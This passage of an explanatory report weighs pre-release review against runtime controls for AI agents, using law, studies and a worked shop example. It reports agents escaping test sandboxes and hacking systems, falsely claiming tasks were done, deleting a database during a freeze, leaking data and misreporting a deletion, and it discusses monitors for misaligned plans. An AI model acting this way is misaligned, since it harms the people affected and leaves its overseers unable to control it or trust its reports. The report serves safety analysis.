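| Anthropic | A threshold for automating AI research; a separate assessment of misaligned models | A review before internal deployment | A Risk Report argues whether the safeguards are enough |
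| Google DeepMind | Levels for AI research and for resisting human control | A safety case review before large-scale use at the levels for AI research | A safety case review before launch |

All three companies now treat internal use as a risk in itself, which matters because agents do much of their work inside the companies. None of them has an outside reviewer who can stop internal use. Anthropic's own management made the decision to pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation.

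### What the laws require, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on these frameworks. It lets each developer set its own thresholds but requires the largest to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news site TensorFeed. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

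A developer must publish a report on a new model and its risks by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. Even before then, its framework must cover danger from internal use, and it must send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

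SB 53 holds developers to what they have written, so disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could end in court. But developers also choose which document the law enforces. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps its *Preparedness Framework* separate. The designated framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical almost word for word. However, its rule on mitigations bars deployment of a model with too much remaining risk and does not expressly promise to halt development. California would probably struggle to fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

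New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

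The value of those audits will depend on what auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit alone would be slow for a company like OpenAI, which went from its first model rated High for cyberattacks to its first rated Critical in seven months.

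The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, to manage risks throughout each system's life and test it before it goes on the market. The refund agent is not on the high-risk list. If the shop sold to European customers, the main duty under the Act would be to make sure they know they are dealing with AI.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

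| Law | Start | When its duties arise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original text; in 2025 the Commission proposed a delay | Before the system goes on the market, then throughout its life |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | When the model goes on the market; lawyers dispute whether earlier |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | At release, at regular intervals for internal use, and within 15 days of an incident |
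| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours of an incident; a published framework throughout |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Once a year for the audit |

Under all of these laws, the developer decides whether to release a model and does not need a regulator's approval first. A regulator can punish a developer for an inadequate review or, in Europe, take the model off the market.

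### The research exemption in Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before then. On this view, a developer could run a dangerous test on an unreleased model and have no duties under the Act, although other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

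The contrary reading starts from Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks another company's computers is acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these developers had meant to keep their agents inside the laboratory.

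Whether the exemption for work before release applies may depend more on the facts of each case than on either general argument. One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Nolan describes as newly released. If that model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption. The claim is much stronger for the second model, which OpenAI had not released.

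By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

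## Limits and monitoring while the agent runs

The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are about containment, which depends on what an agent can reach once it is running. Advocates of runtime controls, which are limits, checks or monitors that act while an agent works, would ask the same about every agent. They think safety has to come mainly from these controls, because no review before release can foresee what an open-ended agent will do.

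An agent that has ten tools and takes twenty steps can call those tools in 10^20 different sequences, even before counting the emails and web pages it might read. Testers who tried a million of those sequences would cover one in a hundred trillion. A limit such as the shop's $5,000 daily cap doesn't need that coverage, because it holds in every sequence. To set a limit, the designer needs to know what the shop can't afford to lose, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do.

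In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue mainly that training alone cannot be relied on to make a model safe. Training produces tendencies from a limited set of examples, while an agent in use receives requests that no training set covers. A rule that a person must approve certain commands still applies when nobody anticipated the request. Release tests have the same limitation as training because they sample only a small part of what an agent will encounter.

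Ng and colleagues point to computer security, where early designers often assumed that a system was safe if its trusted components were correct. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, discredited that assumption. Security engineers now surround components with several independent defences in case one fails.

### Controls at each step

Most of these controls adapt old principles of computer security. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task requires. Denial by default means the harness refuses any action that nobody has explicitly allowed. Isolation confines the agent to a computer or network where its mistakes can do little damage.

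In Ng and colleagues' example, a coding agent that fixes bugs works in a sealed environment with no network access and can write only to certain folders. It may read files and run tests freely, but a person must approve any command that deletes files or publishes code. If a monitor detects a suspicious pattern, the system undoes the agent's changes and alerts someone.

The refund agent needs somewhat different rules.

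| Control | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each email creates a permission to open the sender's order and request one refund, which expires after ten minutes |
| Denial by default | A new tool, such as one for vouchers, does nothing until someone has written its limits |
| Isolation | The harness can connect only to the model service and the shop's three tools |
| Human approval | Staff release any refunds beyond $5,000 a day |
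| Reversible actions | The payment software holds each refund for two hours, during which staff can cancel it |
| Logs | Each entry includes a code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so a later change to any entry is detectable |
| Proof of completion | A case stays open until the harness has checked the result with a source other than the model |

The two-hour delay is necessary because a computer can't recall money from a customer's bank the way it can restore a deleted file from a copy. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days. Staff who had to approve all 100 daily payments might soon stop reading them, so the shop should require human approval only for decisions that are costly or hard to undo.

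The expiring permission in the table follows *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts an agent's tools into five levels of risk and limits how long and how often the agent may use them. It also saves the state of the agent's environment at intervals. When it detects an attack, it returns to a saved state and withdraws the riskier tools, then restores them after a period without trouble. In benchmark tests covering five kinds of attack, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42% on average, compared with an unprotected agent.

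Those results are useful but well short of a guarantee, partly because the system uses a second language model to judge doubtful actions. A fixed limit in ordinary software is more dependable, but it can enforce only rules that a programmer can state exactly.

### Proof before a task counts as finished

An agent may report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Ng and colleagues therefore want the harness to reject such a report unless the record contains evidence that software can check without trusting the model's own account. For a bug fix, this evidence would include the changed lines, a fresh run of the developer's tests and the results, all linked in the log.

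The refund agent's message "I have refunded your $35" doesn't prove that the refund happened. The harness could keep the case open until the payment provider confirms the right amount for the right order, and reopen it if the bank returns the money. The proof would be the courier's delivery date for a refusal under the 30-day rule, and an open case in a staff member's queue for a referral.

Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly presented its work as correct or complete. In 13 cases the model had invented something, such as the six court decisions that a New York lawyer cited in a brief. Eight cases called for looking up the citations, eight for a captured log, and seven for a test run. Because the researchers selected cases that had gone wrong, the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents make false reports.

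They also examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded what the agent's tools returned and nine recorded changes to files, but only two documented that they require proof before accepting the work. Those two were OSWorld, a benchmark for testing agents, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies largely on whatever tests the developers have set up. Some companies may run checks that they don't publish, but most of these systems apparently collect the evidence and leave users to inspect it.

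Proof of completion has two limits. It can be weak, as in an analysis of a coding benchmark, cited by Ng and colleagues, in which 7.8% of apparently correct fixes failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. It is also checked only after the agent has acted. The agent can prove that it paid a refund even when the shop should not have paid it, so the shop still needs limits that apply before the agent acts.

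Some tasks, such as writing a sympathetic reply, have no checkable standard. Ng and colleagues would let the agent write freely and have software check the recipient and attachments before the agent sends the message. If software can't check an action and nobody can safely repeat or reverse it, they would send it to a person for approval. A general assistant might have to make a great many of these requests.

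### The survey of 52 incidents

Ng and colleagues' main evidence for preventive controls is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents, from the launch of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that controls around the model could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly prevented 11. They thought only one, involving Meta's game-playing program CICERO, was mainly a problem with the model's own goals.

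The 77% figure is the share of incidents that coders judged a working runtime control could have prevented, so it doesn't measure how many incidents real controls prevent. The coders knew how each incident ended, and a missing safeguard is easy to name in hindsight. Their list of controls also includes filters for harmful inputs and outputs, and a filter that always recognised harm would prevent almost any incident. Real filters miss some harm and block some harmless work, and the survey doesn't measure how often either happens.

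The coders were also testing their own thesis. The paper's main text gives no figure for how often independent coders agreed, although Ng and colleagues have published their decisions for each case so that others can check them. They describe the result as a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused every incident. Several of the incidents involved chatbots, so only part of the total concerns agents.

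Even with generous allowance for hindsight, the survey supports the narrower conclusion that in most of these cases someone could have placed a check outside the model. For example, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes, a rule requiring approval for destructive commands would have been an ordinary precaution. But a threat model might have led the team to add that rule before release, so the survey can't show that runtime controls work better than advance review. A fairer test would be to give independent analysts only a description of each system, ask them to set its limits, and then check whether those limits would have stopped the incident.

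### Widening autonomy in stages

The ethical review allowed the refund agent to refuse claims on its own only after a three-month trial. Utah is taking the same approach to medical prescriptions, with tight limits that relax as evidence gathers. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who haven't visited a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

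For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a company plan to review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician.

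ABC News reports that to pass the review at the end of each stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services described in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment.

These numbers can rule out common harms but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for a drug whose side effects can kill.

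The agreement figure also depends on how it is counted. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed them, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* The same results could therefore pass or fail a 95% requirement, depending on which review counts. For a third pilot, which covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce required more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

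An agent can also be too cautious. Physicians thought only 69% of the Doctronic AI's referrals to a doctor were appropriate. An unnecessary referral is safer than a bad renewal, but it takes a doctor's time away from other patients.

Staged autonomy suits narrow work, in which one case resembles the next. Five hundred successful acne prescriptions are fairly good evidence about the 501st, but five hundred successful errands by a general office assistant are weak evidence of how it will handle its first contract cancellation. The owner of such an assistant can widen its autonomy one kind of action at a time, for example by letting it book meetings alone while still requiring it to ask before it does anything with a contract.

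The shop could let the refund agent issue larger refunds on its own in stages, raising the limit from $20 to $50 and then $100. It would also need a rule for when to lower the limit. If the shop adopts a new version of the model, the limit should return to $20, because the evidence so far concerns the old version.

### Choosing the limits and answering the alarm

Defenders of review gates accept most of these controls but argue that they cannot replace advance review. Someone has to choose the limits before the agent starts, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. The shop's $5,000 limit came from its threat model. Lin and colleagues also begin with a threat model, which lists six routes of attack and assigns each to particular defences. Advocates of runtime controls can answer that a rough idea of the worst losses is enough to set a limit, which is probably true for theft from the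 shop.

Controls that judge one action at a time would have allowed all eight payments in the smoking kettle case, because the claims were valid and the agent stayed within every limit and could prove each payment. The shop can notice the pattern only if an analyst has anticipated it.

In Utah, officials and doctors disagreed about whether the limits were enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because a physician still approved every renewal. Medical professionals had also reviewed the design before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it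 missed its safety benchmarks. The state's main reason will no longer apply once the AI renews prescriptions before a physician sees them, and the state will then need a different answer to the board's objection.

Monitoring also depends on decisions made in advance, since an alarm is useful only if a particular person must act on it. In some recent incidents, alarms did not lead anyone to stop the agent. The refund agent's supervisor still cannot pause it. Before release, a reviewer should ask who must answer each alarm, how quickly, what that person may switch off, and what happens if nobody answers.

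Suppose a monitor finds another customer's address in one of the agent's replies on a Friday night. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, the harness could stop the agent until Monday. About 300 refund requests would then wait over the weekend, which the shop can tolerate because it allows itself ten days to pay valid claims.

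## How much analysts find before the system runs

The shop set its $5,000 limit and its rule for Friday-night alarms from a description of the refund agent, before the agent had answered any emails. Each rule deals with a problem somebody had already thought of, so whether a shop can rely on such rules depends on how many of the real problems people find by studying a description.

Researchers have measured how well students and professionals apply STRIDE, a method of searching for threats in six categories. For hazard analysis, most of the evidence comes from people who use and recommend it.

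### Precision, recall and the missing list

Researchers score a search for threats with two numbers. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the team reported:

- precision = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + incorrect reports)
- recall = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + missed threats)

Suppose a team's report lists ten threats to the refund agent and eight are real. The report's precision is 80%. The same report would have a recall of 50% if the agent faces 16 real threats in all, but only 20% if it faces 40.

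Measuring precision only requires judging each listed threat, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the real threats, which nobody has for a realistic system. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, add that threat analysis has no agreed end point. Practitioners go back over the same material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important.

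The known total also grows as more people look. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an experiment in live penetration testing, 40 people and one autonomous agent made 128 distinct security findings. Participants with access to a language model averaged 15.3 findings, about 12% of the total, and those without access averaged 5.6, about 4%. A lone tester with 15 findings might reasonably have thought the search was complete, and even the total of 128 may be incomplete.

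Researchers can partly make up for the missing list of threats in two ways. Experts can write a reference list, but recall will look too high if the experts and the participants overlook the same threats. Researchers can also plant flaws in a system so that they know what there is to find, though this measures recall only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

### Students and STRIDE

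Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen wrote *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* because they believed nobody had measured STRIDE's effectiveness or the effort it takes, despite its wide use. They had 57 master's students apply it, and counted valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats. Later papers emphasise different results. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) cites the study as evidence that analysts often overlook threats even when they aim for full coverage. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) summarises it as showing higher precision and recall, with lower productivity.

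*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) later tested two ways of working through the diagram, using a home monitoring system that warns its owner of events such as smoke. Analysts can examine each element separately or each interaction, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the test with 45 students, nearly all in pairs. The original had 110 students, who worked in larger teams and had about twice as long. In the replication, each pair drew a data-flow diagram, listed the threats and described how each might occur.

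The table gives averages per team for both experiments, as Mbaka and Tuma report them.

| Experiment and variant | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Correct per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 4.35 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | 5.3 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 5.9 | 9.5 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

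Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants in precision or productivity. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent but could not show that they were, so the results give a team little help in choosing between them.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The most precise pair in the replication got seven of its eight threats right, while two teams found no correct threats. Another team reported 70 threats, but only seven were correct.

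However, Mbaka and Tuma marked an entry as incorrect if it lacked a proper description or assumption, even when the student had matched the right category to the right element. At least one team using each variant listed many categories without explaining them. With a precision of 40%, some of the other 60% of the threats may therefore have been real but not properly explained.

Recall is even less certain. The replication did not count missed threats. Tuma and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the original study found no significant difference in recall between the two variants, but Mbaka and Tuma wrote in 2022 that it found one.

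The students found fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. Tuma and Mbaka note that experts tend to cover the categories more evenly. The students' gap is worrying for anyone reviewing agents, because the most costly entry in the refund agent's threat model, an email that leads it to pay refunds on many orders, is an elevation of privilege.

### Two professional teams with the same documents

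Students may not represent working engineers well. Tuma and colleagues' 2019 study used seven people from the car industry, all but one of them experienced in threat analysis. They examined a phone app that let drivers and technicians update the software in a vehicle's control units. After a training session, each team had two three-hour sessions.

A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, going through the diagram element by element and ranking the threats at the end. A team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide which assets matter most, then follow those assets through the diagram and skip much of the rest.

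The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. None was clearly wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 had too little detail to judge. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." For the same threat, the eSTRIDE team explained what data an attacker could collect and what that data would give access to. Without the 15 vague entries, the STRIDE team had 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team had 13.

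Much of the apparent gap between students and professionals may come from how each study marked vague entries. Tuma and colleagues left theirs out when they calculated precision, which gave both teams 100%. If they had counted them as incorrect, roughly as Mbaka and Tuma did with their students, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 44%.

Only six threats appeared on both lists, four of high priority and two of low priority. The STRIDE team found no other high-priority threats, while the eSTRIDE team found eight in total. For some of the threats it missed, the STRIDE team had considered the right part of the system but dismissed the danger, with notes such as "Repudiation is not a problem."

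The overlap allows a rough estimate of recall, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. The eSTRIDE team found six of the STRIDE team's 12 threats, which suggests that it found about half of all the threats. It found 13 threats altogether, so the estimated total is 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26. The teams found 19 different threats between them, so by this estimate both missed about seven.

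Tuma and colleagues did not make this estimate, and it should be treated with caution because it assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. Obvious threats, which everyone finds, bias the estimated total downward, while the eSTRIDE team's deliberate neglect of minor threats biases it upward. Whatever the true total, two competent teams with the same documents agreed on fewer than a third of the threats they found between them.

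*Finding security threats that matter*, a longer paper by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues with almost the same title, extended the comparison to two automotive organisations, with 15 participants according to the preprint. Analysts again found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. Security expertise had only a small effect on quality.

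Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and its users may have tried harder because they knew it was new. In the 2019 study, the eSTRIDE team also had an extra member. These are good reasons to doubt the exact ratio, but the advice to start with what the owner most needs to protect takes no extra work to follow. At the shop, that means the payment tool and the customers' addresses.

### Google's trials of STPA

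All of those experiments are about attackers. Most published evidence on hazard analysis for software comes from Google, which since about 2020 has used STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

In an early trial that Mylius describes, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the trial was easily worth the engineers' time. But the judgement was made after the incidents had happened. The figure also doesn't show how many of the trial's other findings were harmless.

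Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, give a fuller example. An automatic system at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure for one important service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that a person could intervene, but nobody received notice, and the reduction eventually caused a significant outage.

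The engineers had paid close attention to how the system calculated a quota and much less to how it received data on current use. An STPA analyst asks about both. Google's engineers report that they have since found hundreds of scenarios in other systems, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They don't estimate how many of those scenarios would have occurred.

In the most convincing case, the analysis came first. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a design for showing road closures on Google Maps. Outside organisations send a list of closed roads, and the software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the update fails to reach the map. The street is still on the next list, so the software finds no change and sends nothing. The map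 shows the street as open for as long as the closure lasts.

Every component in this example works as designed. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues say the team prevented the incident by fixing the design. Readers can't verify that the fix prevented an incident, but they can follow the steps and confirm that the flaw was real. The flaw closely resembles the refund agent's returned payment, in which the order is marked "refunded" but the customer doesn't have the money.

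In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus explains why analysts keep finding this kind of flaw. Software designers generally think carefully about the commands a system gives but spend little time on the information that comes back, and an ordinary data-flow diagram doesn't distinguish the two. He contrasts a 33-box data-flow diagram with a control structure of only four boxes, in which his colleagues immediately saw that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

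The method is harder to spread than these successes suggest. About half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and most attendees didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Google's results therefore depend heavily on a few experts. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller Google project that took about 50 hours. Its presenters called the results accurate but not exhaustive.

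Google's engineers compare STPA with their own earlier practices, such as reviews after outages, and not with HAZOP or FMEA, so their reports can't confirm Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. Some of the benefit may come simply from having good engineers study a design for several weeks.

Safety methods can be compared in controlled experiments. Mbaka and Tuma's 2022 paper describes one in which Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes. Seven doctoral candidates took part, then 11 practitioners, and the quality of the results differed little between the methods in either group. A similar test of STPA would give separate teams the same design and compare the problems they listed with the faults that later appeared.

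### Threat models written by language models

A language model can list threats in minutes, which would remove much of the labour from these methods. Tests of this ability have mostly measured narrower skills, such as classifying threats. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories, and the best was 72% accurate. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now far behind the best available.

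In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on the same kind of task. They concluded that larger models and more training data would not be enough, and that the models needed a better grounding in security concepts. This may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which they did not test.

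In both studies the model had to classify threats, which is much less important than finding them. *ThreatForest* (2026) comes closer to the real task, with software that reads a project's code and then writes threats and attack trees. To limit invention, the software ties each step to evidence from the code, rejects any threat to a component that doesn't exist, and asks a human expert to flag false entries. A panel of language models scored the results. A separate judge, built on a different family of models, came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of judgements. This is a lenient standard of agreement, and the paper acknowledges that a model may share blind spots with the model it is judging. The panel graded what the software wrote, so it may also have failed to notice threats the software missed.

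*ACaM* (2026) studies agents, and its design is better suited to measuring recall. The researchers took ten AI agents and made 14 deliberately vulnerable variants. In some, a tool returns a secret to the model. Others leak data through a hidden channel, or indirectly through shared storage or a second program. The researchers then compared conventional code analysis, a language model, and a combination of the two. Because they had planted the flaws, they knew what each method should find. They are withholding the names of the ten original agents until fixes are released, so the work evidently found real flaws as well. But the planted flaws are all leaks, and a method could find every one of them and still miss other kinds of hazard.

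People will still have to decide which machine-written threats to believe. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment on this in 2024 and piloted it with 41 students. Participants judge a list in which half the threats are real and half are invented, with the help of a data-flow diagram, advice from a language model, both, or neither. The researchers expected that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more false threats. The design measures recall exactly, but only for recognising threats that somebody else has written down.

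### Two weeks with live agents

Analysts can also find faults by having people probe a working system. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in an isolated laboratory. The six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service, and they could run any command on their own virtual computers and edit their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

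The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. For seven of their cases, the table shows what an analyst could have learned from a diagram of the agents and what only the trial revealed.

| What happened | Visible in a diagram | Visible only in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger obtained a list of 124 emails | Strangers' messages reach tools that have the owner's permissions | Which requests the agent would refuse |
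| An agent refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the whole email containing it | Private data, untrusted messages and a way out all meet in one agent | The refusal depended on the wording |
| About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed the mail server | Nothing limits storage | How few emails it took |
| Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days | Each can set off the other, and nothing stops them | They began a joint project of their own |
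| An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | The agent can change its own settings | Why it would do so |
| A researcher's reproaches led an agent to agree to leave the server and ignore other users | Strangers can influence what it does next | An apology could turn into surrender |
| The model's provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | Every answer depends on an outside company | Which subjects set this off |

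The first three cases are ordinary findings for a threat model. Shapira and colleagues had placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so a competent analyst would probably have raised all three within an hour. The lack of restrictions also makes the trial an easy test of desk analysis, because agents with narrower permissions might have failed in ways that were much harder to foresee.

In the email case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a secret and asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole account, and she agreed. The agent then wiped its local email setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

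Probably no analyst would have predicted that sequence, but an analyst could have derived a rule from the diagram that would have stopped it: only the owner may approve changes to the agent's settings. This is a fairly strong argument for desk analysis.

The reproached agent's behaviour is harder to predict before the system runs. The agent had named a researcher in a public post without consent, and the researcher fairly complained. The researcher then rejected each remedy as inadequate, and the agent offered larger and larger concessions, including ignoring other users. Limiting the agent's tools would not have prevented this, because ignoring users requires no tool. If an angry customer had the same effect on the refund agent, the shop would notice only if the harness counted unanswered emails.

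A diagram can also be wrong about the system itself. During the trial, the agents started background programs with no end point and created memory files for strangers, which a diagram drawn on the first day would not have shown. It would have shown the scheduled tasks, but these often failed to run.

Desk analysis can also overestimate threats. Shapira and colleagues describe five further cases in which the agents resisted. For example, they refused to help fake an email and recognised a malicious broadcast as a violation of policy. A careful analyst would have listed both as threats. People have to test whether a particular model will go along with an attack, and a single refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt.

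Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, since one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. No one wrote a threat model before the trial, so the middle column of the table reflects hindsight.

### What a reviewer can expect from a diagram

At the design gate, a reviewer can expect a competent team to find missing limits and open paths, such as one from a stranger's email to a payment tool. The evidence for this is moderate. In the STRIDE experiments, most teams found several valid threats within a few hours, but they worked on conventional systems and many participants were students. A reviewer can also expect analysts who use STPA to find missing feedback. The evidence for that is a handful of cases that Google chose to publish, although anyone can check the logic of the road-closure flaw.

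The reviewer should also assume that a single team has missed many threats, including some serious ones. Tuma and colleagues' two lists are direct evidence of this, but the estimate that each team found about half is based on one pair of teams. The evidence that diagrams cannot predict a model's behaviour is stronger in one respect, because Shapira and colleagues documented what models actually did, but it doesn't show how common such surprises are.

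The shop can make its own estimate by having two people separately list threats to the refund agent. If each finds eight and four threats are on both lists, the estimated total is 16. Together they have found 12, so about four are probably still missing. Before release, the shop could then set up a copy of the agent with invented orders and a payment tool that moves no money, and ask staff to spend a week trying to cheat, confuse and upset it.

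## Whether passing tests predicts conduct after release

Suppose the shop's staff send the copy of the refund agent 500 emails during that week, about as many as customers send on a normal day, and it makes no serious mistakes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agent never makes them. An agent that made a serious mistake on one email in 1,000 would still have about a 61% chance of handling all 500 without one.

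### How much a clean test rules out

If an agent fails on a share p of emails, its chance of handling n independent emails without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Passing all 500 emails therefore rules out failure rates above 0.6% at that confidence level, but a rate of 0.6% would still mean three failures a day at the shop.

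When a test of any size finds no failures, the next batch of the same size could still contain about three. Ruling out rare failures therefore takes a lot of testing.

| What the shop wants to claim | Highest failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure a day | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| At most one failure a week | 1 in 3,500 | 10,500 |
| At most one failure a year | 1 in 182,500 | About 550,000 |

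At the shop's volume, the trials in the last row would take three years, and aviation's numerical targets are far stricter. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developers then fix the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. They also need new emails, since an agent adjusted until it passes on 500 particular emails may do worse on others.

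AI developers can run many more trials than a shop can. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. A monitor graded the results by severity, and none received the top grade, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The 3/n rule puts the rate of such flags below about one in 18,000 tasks. But this bound applies only to what the monitor flags in one company's coding work, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

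### An agent that keeps trying

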